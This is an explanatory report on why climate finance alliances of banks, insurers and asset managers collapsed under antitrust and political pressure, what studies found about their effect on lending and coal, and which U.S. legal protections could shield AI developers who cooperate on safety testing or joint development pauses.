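The concession came too late to bring back any members who had left, though it may have helped keep the last dozen. In 2024 UNEP replaced the alliance with a discussion group, the Forum for Insurance Transition to Net Zero, which also includes organisations from outside the industry. *Global Insurers' Climate Alliance Relaunches After Member Exodus* (Jessop, 2024) describes the forum's membership requirements as weaker than the alliance's.

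### How the banks tried to save their alliance

Even before the Wall Street banks left, the Net-Zero Banking Alliance was under pressure from its greener members. In March 2024, Triodos and two other small banks complained that the new guidelines gave banks "too much latitude", according to *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*, an archive kept by the campaign group BankTrack. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Wall Street Clashes With Green Bankers Fed Up With Oil Agenda* noted that several banks were reviewing their membership because they thought the alliance had conceded too much to Wall Street. The alliance therefore risked losing members whether it tightened its rules or relaxed them.

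The Net-Zero Banking Alliance relaxed its requirements in April 2025. More than 80% of members voted, and 90% of the votes were in favour, according to Furness of Reuters. The requirement to aim for 1.5°C became a goal of "well below" 2°C, "striving for 1.5°C". The new guidance recommended that members set targets but no longer required it. BankTrack's *'Net Zero banks' turn their back on crucial 1.5ºC climate target* (2025) explains that the alliance also dropped a rule that, from November 2025, would have extended the targets to capital markets business, such as arranging bond sales for oil companies.

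The alliance's chair, Shargiil Bashir of First Abu Dhabi Bank, told Furness that technology and government policy were moving more slowly than banks had expected in 2021. The alliance also hoped to recruit banks in countries whose plans did not match 1.5°C. More than 100 members had set sector targets based on this stricter limit, so many were voting to make optional something they had already done.

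The change had a legal advantage that Bashir did not mention, because a bank that follows a recommendation is much harder to portray as a party to an agreement. But the vote did not alter what members had done during four years under the old rules, so it gave existing members little protection against a suit over that period.

Triodos quit the same day because the rules had become too weak. Three much larger banks left over the summer, even though the weaker rules gave them less to object to. On August 27 the alliance suspended its work and asked members whether to replace the membership group with a published framework. By then it had removed the member list and the pledge from its website, according to ESG Dive.

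The members agreed, and on October 3 the alliance announced that it would "cease operations immediately". Its target-setting guidance remained public. *Zeroing Out* (Grogan-Fenn, 2025) reports that the guidance was in its fourth version and that a spokesperson said banks would help plan how to continue the work over the next six to twelve months. A bank can now follow the guidance without promising its competitors anything, which leaves a plaintiff much less to challenge.

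### The asset managers' smaller promise

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its activities sooner and survived. On December 20, 2024, leaders of the House Judiciary Committee demanded information from its American members by January 10. BlackRock left just before the deadline, telling clients that membership had "subjected us to legal inquiries from various public officials", according to NYU Stern's *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025).

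Ropes & Gray recounts that within days the initiative stopped tracking members' progress and took down its commitment statement and list of signatories. JPMorgan's asset management arm then left, citing the suspension. In October 2025 the initiative announced it would stop asking managers to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

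The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative relaunched on February 25, 2026, the day Vanguard signed the settlement that bars Vanguard from joining. The initiative said more than 250 managers, equal to about three-quarters of its 2024 membership, had accepted a statement with seven commitments instead of ten (Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, 2026). Few of them were American, though T. Rowe Price was one. In the new statement, the initiative also stresses that what a manager can do depends on its clients and on government policy. ESG Dive interprets this as partly a response to the Republicans' criticism.

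### What the firms said, and what they kept

Slaughter and May's *Does antitrust law stand in the way of Net Zero Alliances?* observes that most of the large American banks gave no clear reason for leaving. Their silence is hard to interpret. A bank worried about antitrust law would not want to say so, because a plaintiff could quote the statement in court, and a bank that had lost interest in the climate would not want to announce that either. Munich Re did blame the law, but that may not have been its real reason, since antitrust risk is a respectable explanation for leaving a group whose targets have become inconvenient.

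Banks outside the United States gave fuller explanations, though in guarded language. Sumitomo Mitsui cited "international trends", according to ESG Today's *Sumitomo Mitsui Becomes First Japanese Bank to Exit Net Zero Banking Alliance*. Nomura told The Japan Times that it was adapting to rules and economic conditions that differ by region. UBS (2025) said it had strengthened its own expertise since 2021, and Canada's TD Bank and Bank of Montreal gave similar reasons.

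Nearly all the members that left said they would keep their own climate targets. The first four Canadian banks to leave said so on the day they left, according to Insurance Journal's *Four Canadian Banks Quit Climate Group as Exodus Begun by Wall* (2025). Barclays kept its 2050 goal and its plan to arrange $1 trillion of sustainable and transition finance by 2030. Firms worried about antitrust law would be expected to keep their targets, because the law does not stop a bank from setting its own.

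Firms that never meant to change much could also have said they would keep their targets when they left, because an empty target requires no change. Keeping the targets once they became expensive would be better evidence of commitment, but a statement made on the day of departure cannot show whether a firm did so.

Unlike the other large banks that left the alliance, Wells Fargo also dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050. It did so in March 2025, about three months after leaving, and a coalition of attorneys general soon ended its investigation of the bank. Some officials wanted banks to give up even the targets they had set on their own. Tennessee's attorney general, for example, praised Wells Fargo's decision in *TN Attorney General Skrmetti and Coalition Score Victory for Consumer Choice* and said he hoped the other large banks would follow.

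### Antitrust, the election and state business

Antitrust accusations alone did not drive out the six big American banks. Nineteen states demanded documents from them in October 2022, and all six stayed for more than two years. Many insurers left their alliance during that time, but Insurance Journal noted in July 2023 that other alliances facing the same political pressure had lost few members.

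Two events in late 2024 each gave banks a reason to leave the banking alliance. Donald Trump won the presidency on November 5, and the states filed the coal suit on November 27. The suit showed that the states would act on the legal theory in their letters, and the election made it likely that the federal government would support them. Goldman Sachs left the alliance in early December, too soon after both events to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

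The November 2024 election cannot explain the earlier exits, because the insurers left in 2023 and two large asset managers quit Climate Action 100+ in February 2024. The election probably did make it harder for firms to wait out a threat they already took seriously. Banks that stayed in the alliance could no longer hope, as they could in 2023, that federal officials would continue to leave them alone.

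Firms that operate in both the United States and Europe offer better evidence. When BlackRock scaled back its part in Climate Action 100+, it transferred the membership to its international arm. State Street's European entities belong to the relaunched asset managers' initiative, although the company is still a defendant in the coal suit. A manager that had stopped caring about the climate would have no reason to keep its European business in these groups. The split strongly suggests that American pressure influenced these decisions, but that pressure could have been legal, political or commercial, and European clients may also have wanted the pledges.

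State contracts gave firms a more immediate reason to leave. Texas had put several banks under review as possible energy boycotters. The reviews threatened the banks' fees from municipal bonds, which states and cities sell to borrow money for roads and schools. In January 2025, after Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had left the alliance, the Texas Attorney General announced that he would close their reviews too.

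Vanguard had faced a similar choice in 2022. It wanted a federal regulator's permission to own larger stakes in utilities, and Republican attorneys general cited its membership in the asset managers' initiative as a reason to refuse. Vanguard left the initiative about a week later, according to NYU Stern. Both firms could gain something specific by leaving. But this motive cannot explain why the Japanese agricultural bank Norinchukin left, unless it did far more business with American states than one would expect.

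### Profits, stricter rules and weak promises

Some analysts think the banks left simply to make more money. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* calls the real reason "unclear" but considers the shift in American climate policy the most important one. Trump was expected to favour oil and gas and cut support for clean energy, which would make fossil fuel projects more profitable to finance. ABN AMRO was a member of the alliance at the time and may have preferred an economic explanation to a legal one.

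Higher profits in oil and gas would explain a change in lending better than they explain the exits. The alliance never required banks to stop financing fossil fuels, as BankTrack often complained, and the four largest American commercial banks were among the world's leading lenders to the industry while they were members. A bank could usually lend more to an oil company without resigning. The insurers' exits also came while President Biden was subsidising clean energy. Expected profits may still have mattered to banks worried about missing their 2030 targets.

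The timing of several departures is consistent with members leaving over stricter rules. Insurers left shortly before their first targets were due. Climate Action 100+ lost its big asset managers eight months after it began pressing companies to carry out transition plans, and State Street said the group's approach would not be consistent with State Street's own "independent approach", according to *Big firms with $7 tn exit climate investment pressure group* (2024). Climate Action 100+ (2024) replied that it had always asked for more than disclosure and that 60 investors had joined since the new phase began.

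The banks' alliance had also tightened its rules in 2024. SEJ's *Banking Alliance Aimed At Limiting Fossil Fuel Investments Collapses* quotes a campaigner who said that banks got "cold feet" as deadlines for detailed transition plans approached. Before Royal Bank of Canada left, its chief executive, Dave McKay, expressed a similar concern. He described the alliance as a source of "rules around what you can and can't do" and said it might not be the right mechanism, according to GTR's *Top Canadian banks latest to pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*.

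However, HSBC, Barclays and UBS all left after the April vote had made the targets optional, which suggests that strict rules were not the main reason for the departures. Strict rules may have pushed out some earlier members, but they cannot explain these three exits. The explanations based on strict rules and legal risk also overlap, because stricter rules give a plaintiff more grounds to allege an agreement.

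Critics on both the left and the right suspected that the promises had been weak from the start. BlackRock lent support to this view when it told clients that membership "didn't impact the way we managed client portfolios." Weak commitments explain why moderate pressure was enough to make members leave, since a bank that gained little from an alliance would not spend years in court to stay in it. They do not explain why a firm left in a particular month, because staying in a group that demands nothing is easy. The next section examines whether the banks' pledges changed their lending.

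### From New York to Zurich

The exits began in the United States and spread to other countries. JPMorgan left on January 7, 2025, and four Canadian banks followed ten days later. Japanese banks left in March and British banks in July and August. Switzerland's UBS left a week after Britain's Barclays. Some of these banks do a lot of business in the United States, and The Japan Times linked the exits to pressure on lenders operating there.

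Australian banks' decisions fit the idea that exposure to American business mattered. Macquarie, which earns much of its income abroad, left early in 2025. The country's four largest banks, which focus on domestic customers, told reporters that year that they were still members and that their climate commitments had not changed since Trump took office, according to the journalist Andrew Cornell. However, five banks are a very small sample, and Macquarie differs from the other four in many other ways.

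Most large banks in the euro area were still members in April 2025. They may have had less to fear from American officials, or their own regulators and customers may have expected more from them on climate. A bank's location affects its legal risk, the political pressure it faces and who its clients are, so the order in which banks left cannot show which of these factors explains their decisions.

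### Why each exit made the next one easier

ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* quotes the bank as saying that, with most global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition." Other members hinted at the same motive more indirectly. HSBC's *Statement on the Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) said the bank was leaving "like many of our global peers", and UBS used almost the same words. The Spanish insurer Grupo Catalana Occidente mentioned "the recent departures" when it left the insurers' alliance in 2023.

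Departures leave the remaining members more exposed to legal action. The alliance had six large American banks that an attorney general could target in November 2024, and only JPMorgan on January 6, 2025. Three small American banks remained after JPMorgan left (Rives, 2025, *With JPMorgan gone, all major US banks have now left global climate*). A firm that leaves generally does not have to pay damages for what the others do afterwards, so fewer firms are left to share them.

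The pledge also becomes less useful to those who stay. Suppose a bank asks an oil company for a plan to cut emissions before it renews a loan. If most large banks ask for the same plan, the company has little reason to go elsewhere. If half of them have left the alliance, the company can borrow from one of those instead, and the bank that kept its pledge loses a client. Investors comparing banks also gain less from a common method when the biggest banks no longer have to use it.

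Suppose ten similar banks belong to an alliance. Each gains $2 million a year for every other member, because clients have fewer places to escape the alliance's standards. Investigations and political attacks cost the group $100 million a year, shared equally. With ten members, each bank gains $18 million and pays $10 million, so it stays. If three leave for reasons of their own, each of the other seven gains only $12 million and pays about $14 million, so all seven want to leave, even though none has changed its mind about the climate.

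Departures by large firms do not always expose the remaining members to more legal and political risk. As these firms leave, the alliance controls less of the market, so a court would find it harder to conclude that the remaining members could harm competition. A small European bank may also attract no more attention in Texas after JPMorgan leaves than it did before. Growing exposure is therefore the best explanation for the rapid American exits, while the falling value of membership better explains why Barclays left.

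Success can also weaken an alliance. HSBC and UBS both thanked the banking alliance for helping banks set their first targets and said they were ready to continue without it. The guidance was public, so a bank could leave and keep using it. Once members had learned how to set a target, they still faced political pressure for belonging, but the remaining benefits were mostly symbolism and the company of other banks.

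An alliance can survive the exit of large members. BlackRock, JPMorgan and State Street together removed nearly $14 trillion in assets from Climate Action 100+ in a day, according to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024). Hundreds of investors remained, many of them pension funds and other asset owners, which had less reason to compete with the managers that left. The asset managers' initiative lost BlackRock but relaunched with a commitment that its remaining members, most of them outside the United States, were willing to sign.

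No court had ruled against the Net-Zero Banking Alliance when it closed. The closest any court came was on August 1, 2025, when Judge Kernodle let most of the coal suit against the asset managers continue. Barclays announced its exit the same day, so the ruling can hardly have caused it. UBS left six days later, and the alliance suspended its work before the end of the month. Either could have been responding to the ruling, but UBS attributed its exit to an annual review of its memberships, and the alliance said only that it was responding to its members.

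## What studies measured about lending, coal and borrowing costs

Republican officials said the alliances were depriving coal and oil companies of money, while many climate campaigners said the pledges changed nothing. Most of the research is closer to the campaigners' view. The main exception is coal, where banks that restricted lending under their own policies seem to have had a large effect.

### The alliance banks' loans

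*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared 34 banking groups that had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 297 that had not, using the European Central Bank's records of nearly all company loans in the euro area from 2018 to 2023.

Oil companies may simply have wanted fewer loans, so the economists compared alliance members with other banks. For example, a member's lending to the sectors it has targeted might fall by 5% after it joins, while its other lending grows by 1%. That six-point gap would look like divestment, but the pledge would explain none of it if banks outside the alliance showed the same gap over the same years. In their strictest test, the economists also compared members and non-members that lent to the same company in the same year, so that changes in the company's demand for credit would largely cancel out.

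Member banks showed no sign of divestment. Their lending to targeted sectors rose by about 1% relative to the comparison group, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a cut of more than 2.7% with 95% confidence. Members were also three percentage points more likely to start lending to a new company in a targeted sector. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. Joining raised the banks' ESG ratings by more than half a notch on average.

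Some of these results are more certain than others. The strictest test of lending to mining companies is consistent with anything from a 13% cut to a 12% increase. Worldwide data rule out a cut of more than 4%, but they combine coal with oil, gas and metal ores, so a cut in lending to coal alone could be hard to detect. The emissions test covered 844 companies and cannot rule out a fall of about 7%. The biggest limitation is probably that the data end about two years after the alliance began, while most of the targets were for 2030.

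Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks’ Climate Commitments*, studied 59 banking groups that accounted for nearly 40% of worldwide syndicated lending (large loans made jointly by several banks) from 2015 to 2022. These banks reduced their lending to high-emission industries, but those that had signed climate commitments did not reliably cut more than those that had not. The study mainly tests older commitments on disclosure and responsible finance, and uses net-zero pledges only as an additional check. It also measures emissions by industry, so it would not detect a bank moving its lending from a high-emission steelmaker to a cleaner one.

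*Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) found that banks with climate commitments moved credit from companies with high direct emissions to companies with low ones. The high emitters then invested less but did not become cleaner. This account comes from Hale and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper. Sastry and colleagues warn that studies of this kind often rely on emissions figures that companies report voluntarily or that data firms estimate, and that the results are very sensitive to how researchers define a polluter.

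*Cross-border Green Lending* (Capera Romero and Artiga Gonzalez, 2025) found that cross-border green lending grew after banks joined the alliance, mostly in advanced economies. However, conventional lending to the same green sectors often fell substantially, so some of the growth may be conventional loans relabeled as green.

Investors seem to have expected at first that the pledge would cost banks money. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that the founding members' share prices fell an average of 2% when they joined, while later signings and exits had no significant effect. The founders all joined on the same day, so other news about large banks could account for some of the fall. If the estimate is right, shareholders took the pledge more seriously in April 2021 than when banks abandoned it.

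### Coal policies that banks adopted alone

*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (Green and Vallee, 2024) examines bank policies that limit or end financing of coal mines and coal-fired power plants, which are narrower than net-zero pledges. Many banks have published such policies, and the paper estimates that these banks had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt financing.

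*Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* compares coal companies whose regular banks adopted strict policies with coal companies in the same country whose banks adopted weak policies or none. A company with one standard deviation more exposure to the policies (a typical difference between companies) issued 20% less debt a year. The exposed companies found little replacement funding, and their power plants were more likely to close. The journal version estimates that the policies prevented 0.62 gigatons of emissions between 2015 and 2021, down from one gigaton in an earlier version. Both figures are rough.

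Their method would give misleading results if the strictest banks happened to serve coal companies that were already failing. The researchers looked for this pattern in earlier lending and did not find it. They also cite a study with the opposite result, in which banks promised to stop financing mountaintop removal, a destructive form of coal mining, but did not follow their own policies.

The findings of Green and Vallee and those of Sastry and colleagues can both be true. A "no new coal plants" policy is easy to check, while a bank can meet a 2030 power-sector target in many ways and at many speeds. Coal companies also depend heavily on bank debt and cannot easily switch lenders.

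Both sides in the antitrust dispute could use the coal results. The banks could argue that most of the period studied preceded their alliance, so they had evidently cut coal lending without it. The attorneys general could answer that the cuts hurt because so many large lenders made them, which is why an agreement among lenders is a concern.

### Companies that investors pressed

The best test of Climate Action 100+ is Hastreiter's *Can investor coalitions drive corporate climate action?* (2024, revised 2025), which compared companies on the initiative's list with other large emitters in the same industries. Its data on carbon intensity (emissions per unit of output) covered 226 companies, 90 of them on the list, from 2014 to 2022.

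Hastreiter found that the initiative had no effect on carbon intensity or climate disclosure. Companies on its list set more ambitious targets for 2035 and 2050, but not for 2025. Most of that improvement came from the 61 companies that investors chose to add in 2018, perhaps because they expected those companies to agree. The effect was small and uncertain among the 100 companies that the initiative had chosen only for the size of their emissions.

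Hastreiter cites a 2025 study by Chuah and colleagues that, unlike his, found that the listed companies had reduced their carbon intensity. He objects that they measured emissions per dollar of revenue, which can fall just because oil prices rise. Hastreiter works for a research centre that supplies data to Climate Action 100+, though this would give him more reason to find success than failure. His main carbon-intensity figures end in 2022, the year before the initiative first explicitly asked for emission cuts.

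Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) compared companies that adopted net-zero targets with similar ones that had not, and found little evidence of large or immediate emission cuts. They looked only at the near term, and a company that promises net zero by 2050 may not have planned to do much that soon.

None of this settles whether shareholders restricted output. A coal company can mine half as much coal without changing its emissions per ton, so Hastreiter's test could miss the restriction the states allege. Another of his results fits less well with the states' theory, which depends on combined stakes giving investors power. The members' average combined stake in the listed companies rose from 4% in 2017 to 19.5% in 2023, but he found no general sign that companies changed more when members held a larger combined stake in them.

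### Coal from 2019 to 2022

In the coal suit, the states point out that the listed companies' output fell by 19.2% between 2019 and 2022 while the price of thermal coal rose by 25.5%. The National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Production Trends 1980-2024* (2025) and *Most Requested Coal Statistics* (2024) compile official national data that show what happened between those years. Quantities are in millions of short tons, and prices are in dollars per short ton, not adjusted for inflation.

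| Year | Output | Average price at the mine | Average cost to electric utilities | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 706 | $36.07 | $39.99 | 94 |
| 2020 | 535 | $31.41 | $37.49 | 69 |
| 2021 | 577 | $36.45 | $38.68 | 85 |
| 2022 | 594 | $54.46 | $45.96 | 86 |
| 2023 | 578 | $54.04 | $48.88 | 100 |

Output and prices usually fall together when customers want less coal, but when producers hold coal back, output falls and prices rise. Output and prices both fell in 2020 and both rose in 2021 and 2022, which looks like demand collapsing and then recovering. Comparing only 2019 with 2022 makes the change look like the work of a cartel, because output was lower in 2022 and prices were higher.

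CleanTechnica's *In 2020, U.S. Coal Production Fell To Its Lowest Level Since 1965* (2021) reprints an explanation of the collapse from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office. A mild winter and then the pandemic kept natural gas prices low, so power companies burned gas instead of coal. Coal-fired generation fell by 20% in a year, and coal exports fell by 26%. The industry had also been losing customers for a long time, and by the EIA's count, U.S. coal power capacity had dropped by nearly a third since 2008.

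Mines did not return to their 2019 output even though coal was so expensive. Mining Weekly's *US coal output forecast to rise by 3% this year* (2022) reports that in May 2022 the EIA expected railway congestion and shortages of workers and equipment to limit production. S&P Global adds that mines take a long time to expand and that few producers wanted to risk expanding for a price spike that might soon end. Shareholders who pressed for restraint would have reinforced that caution, but the national figures cannot show by how much.

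The price increase was also very uneven. Coal exports to Europe rose by 50% in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. That year, the price of bituminous coal, the harder kind that American mines export and sell to steelmakers, rose by 59%, while the price of subbituminous coal, from the Powder River Basin, rose by about 17%, according to Industrial Info Resources' *EIA*. Electric utilities paid 15% more for coal in 2022 than in 2019, roughly the same as general inflation. But their costs kept rising in 2023, probably because many buy coal under long contracts, so price increases reach them late.

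A July 2020 forecast allows a rough check of the states' claim. The EIA (2020) predicted that coal output would fall by 29% that year and grow by 7% in 2021, which implies about 537 million tons in 2021. Mines produced 577 million tons. Output was therefore higher than the government had expected before two of the three managers had joined any climate initiative. This does not rule out that the managers reduced output, because demand for coal in 2021 was also higher than forecast, and mines might have produced even more without any pressure.

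The comparison between listed and private mines is better evidence, but the result depends on the area compared. Total American coal output fell by 16% from 2019 to 2022. If the listed companies mined 45% of the coal in 2019, everyone else's output must have fallen by about 13%, only six points less than the listed companies' output. In the Powder River Basin, the states' figures imply a gap of about 24 points.

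Even a gap that large can arise without any action by shareholders. For example, a listed mine and a private mine might each have produced 10 million tons in 2019. If a power plant that bought 2 million tons a year from the listed mine then closed, while the private mine's customers bought slightly more, the listed mine might produce 8 million tons in 2022 and the private mine 10.6 million.

The output figures would be identical if the power plant had stayed open but the listed mine's directors had refused to supply it because they feared losing their seats at the next shareholder vote. An economist would need the mines' contracts, costs and board papers to tell the two cases apart. Florian Ederer, an economist at Boston University, told S&P Global that the states would win easily if they found direct agreements, but that it would otherwise be "very difficult to disentangle" the investors'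 influence from everything else in the market.

### Investors who own competitors

The coal suit revived an older dispute about common ownership, where one investor holds stakes in rival firms. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of two airlines. If one airline cuts its fares, it might earn $10 million more while its rival loses $15 million. The first airline's other shareholders gain, but the fund loses $500,000 overall. The fund would prefer that the airlines compete less, and managers who want its votes may know this without anyone telling them.

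José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu tested this idea on American air routes in a study that began the modern debate. They compared fares on the same routes as the airlines' shareholders changed, including after BlackRock bought the fund manager Barclays Global Investors in 2009. They estimated that common ownership had raised fares by about 3 to 7%.

The main objection to the airline research concerns how it measured common ownership. Its index combines the overlap among the airlines' shareholders with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. If an airline cuts flights on a route, both fares and the index may change, even if ownership stays the same. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the airline data in 2022 and concluded that passenger shares, not ownership, explained the index's link with fares. Other critics doubt the mechanism because airline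 managers set fares, and it is unclear how an index fund's preferences would reach those managers.

Ederer and Tecu (2025) review the research since then and report evidence from airlines, banking, pharmaceuticals and venture capital that common ownership can raise prices or keep new competitors out. They acknowledge that the results are contested and depend on the method and the industry. Tecu co-wrote the original airline study, so the review is not neutral.

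This research suggests that overlapping ownership could weaken competition without any agreement. That makes the states' Clayton Act claim more plausible but doesn't help prove a conspiracy. The airline results may also apply poorly to coal, because index funds own the utilities that buy coal, while airlines' customers are mostly individual passengers.

### What Texas's boycott law cost borrowers

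*Gas, Guns, and Governments* (Garrett and Ivanov, 2023) measured the cost of the campaign against ESG by studying what happened after Texas passed its 2021 laws against banks that limit business with the energy and gun industries. Five of the largest municipal bond underwriters, which buy bonds from cities and school districts and resell them to investors, left the state.

The two economists compared Texas borrowers that had relied on those five banks with borrowers that had not. Borrowing costs for the first group rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points, Quartz reports, or $41,000 a year on a $10 million bond. Cities also held fewer auctions for their bonds and more often negotiated with a single bank. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here’s What It Cost*, the departed banks had underwritten about 35% of the debt in the market, and the extra interest came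 to between $303 million and $532 million on $32 billion of bonds.

The estimate covers only the first eight months, when the disruption was probably greatest. Other banks could later have moved in and brought costs down, so the figure shouldn't be multiplied by the number of years the laws have existed. But if the exits also raised costs for borrowers that had never used the five banks, a comparison within Texas would miss some of the damage. The estimate also combines the effects of the energy law and the gun law, so it can't show what the energy law cost alone.

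The Texas result supports one part of the attorneys general's argument, that customers pay more when several large banks stop serving them, even in a market with many other banks. A state law caused this in Texas towns, and Green and Vallee found something similar among coal companies.

### Small effects and large damages

Studies that find little effect help defendants, because a plaintiff must prove a loss to recover treble damages. The conspiracy claim in the coal suit also fails under the rule of reason if there was no harm to competition. But the studies of bank lending do not test how three shareholders affected coal mines, and Hastreiter did not measure output.

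An effect too small for any of these methods to detect could still be expensive. Suppose power companies buy 400 million tons of coal a year at $40 a ton, and investor pressure raises the price by 1%. The overcharge is $160 million a year, or $480 million once damages are tripled. Proving it would be very hard, because the average price at the mine rose by 51% between 2019 and 2022 for many other reasons. But a defendant would have to consider the chance that a jury would believe the states' expert.

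A bank that defends itself in court by saying its pledge changed nothing is also telling its clients, its regulators and the campaigners who praised it that the promise was empty. This defence did not spare the banks an investigation. The states investigated six American members of an alliance whose European members, as far as Sastry and colleagues could measure, kept lending to the sectors they had targeted much as before.

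## Which legal protections hold, and against whom

Before competitors agree to cooperate, they need legal protection more reliable than a good argument at trial. American law offers several kinds, from a federal agency's published opinion to an act of Congress. The kinds that are easier to get restrain only the federal agencies, but state attorneys general brought most of the pressure on the climate alliances.

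### Guidelines and letters

From 2000 to December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors, with "safety zones" for agreements they would ordinarily not challenge. One zone covered firms that together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do similar work, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, a submission by the technology policy institute ITIF.

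The safety zones would have been a poor fit for AI developers. The leading developers together surely hold more than 20% of the market for the most advanced models. Two of them could have done joint research while three others competed, but a project that included every leading developer would have left too few rivals outside it. The guidelines therefore gave the least assurance to agreements that included the most developers, which are also the most likely to slow a race. Neither zone applied to agreements that are illegal per se, so a joint pause might not have qualified, however small.

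A firm inside a safety zone had only the agencies' assurance. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) wants the zones restored but acknowledges that they never conferred immunity. A judge hearing a suit by Texas or by a customer did not have to follow them. The agencies could also withdraw them, and did so in the last weeks of the Biden administration without offering a replacement.

A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter is worth having, if only because it makes criminal charges unlikely. But it does not bind the FTC, the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. In 2020 the department warned that parts of its 2015 letter to an engineering standards body were out of date. The process often takes months, according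 to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which is too slow for a developer that has just found a dangerous flaw in its own model and suspects its rivals' models share it.

### A statute for joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection because it is a law and also limits the states. It guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify both federal agencies, it also limits damages to the actual loss. The rule-of-reason guarantee applies in actions under federal antitrust law "or under any State law similar to the antitrust laws" (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

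Suppose two AI developers sign a contract to test each other's models, then notify the agencies. A court later finds the project cost their customers $50 million. The developers owe $50 million instead of $150 million, and Texas cannot avoid that limit by suing under its own antitrust statute.

The Act's guarantee covers people only when they are "making or performing a contract", so it may not protect a researcher who phones a counterpart at another company. It also covers organisations that write technical standards, but a company that helps write a standard and profits from it can still owe treble damages. The biggest gap is for pauses, because the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead concludes that a development pause may not qualify. He suggests that Congress add an exception for pauses that respond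 to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review.

### The exemption before Congress

A full exemption would take the protected conduct out of antitrust law. Congress has done this for a related problem, the sharing of information about cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could ordinarily share this information without breaking antitrust law, but many companies were still nervous. Twenty months later, Congress turned the assurance into a statutory exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

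On July 23, 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in each chamber introduced a similar bill for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information and assistance about six named risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce those risks. Before a joint delay, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction, but would not have to wait for approval.

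The bill takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 act. That definition includes the competition provisions the FTC enforces and state antitrust laws as far as they are consistent with federal law. The sponsors added that the laws are consistent "to the extent they do not conflict". They presumably want to stop ordinary state antitrust claims, such as those in the coal suit. But a state that passed a law specifically against AI pauses would argue that its law conflicts with federal law and so falls outside the exemption. Congress has to address state laws explicitly because the Supreme Court held in *California v. ARC America* (1989) that federal antitrust law does not automatically displace them.

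The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a listed risk. At most an insubstantial part of their conduct could serve other purposes. A judge can rarely decide this from the complaint alone, so an exempt developer could face the same demands for documents as BlackRock and win only after years of litigation.

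Mixed motives would cause trouble too. Suppose a developer three months behind its rivals agrees to a 90-day delay because it sincerely fears that the newest models help people make nerve agents. If one of its executives also wrote in an email that the delay would let the company catch up, a plaintiff would show that email to the jury.

The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a joint delay if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the department showed that the delay would probably increase the listed risks overall. One of those risks is that a hostile country will steal or develop dangerous AI, so an administration opposed to a delay could argue that it would help Chinese developers catch up. The administration would have to persuade a judge, and on that ground it could only end the delay, not collect damages.

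No antitrust exemption would protect AI companies from everything that happened to the climate alliances. Under the AI bill, officials could still use consumer protection law, state boycott laws and congressional subpoenas.

Exemptions can also expire, as the universities' did. The 2015 cybersecurity act lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. ArcaMax reports that a long renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Most of those objections probably had little to do with antitrust, but the antitrust protection was in the same bill and stalled with it. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would extend the act through fiscal 2035.

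### When the law requires the conduct

If Congress ordered every developer to hold each new model for 60 days of testing, developers would not need to agree among themselves to do it, so there would be no agreement to challenge under Section 1. Felstead considers this the easy case, because a pause that the law requires does not violate antitrust law. A legal duty protects companies against every kind of plaintiff. It also prevents them from leaving on a week's notice, the problem that ruined the banking alliance.

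The government must actually require the conduct, though. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. A 2026 executive order creates a similar problem for AI developers because it asks them to give the government 30 days to review new models but does not require it. A developer may offer 90 days on its own, but Just Security warns that several developers risk an antitrust claim if they agree to offer 90 so that none is at a competitive disadvantage.

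A duty under state law is less secure, because state AI rules could disappear much as California's truck rules did. The House draft that would renew the cybersecurity act would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

| Instrument | What it covers | Justice Department | FTC | State attorneys general | Private plaintiffs |
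|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Types of agreement the agencies choose to describe; the 2000 guidelines are withdrawn | Not bound, but usually follows them | Not bound, but usually follows them | Not bound | Not bound |
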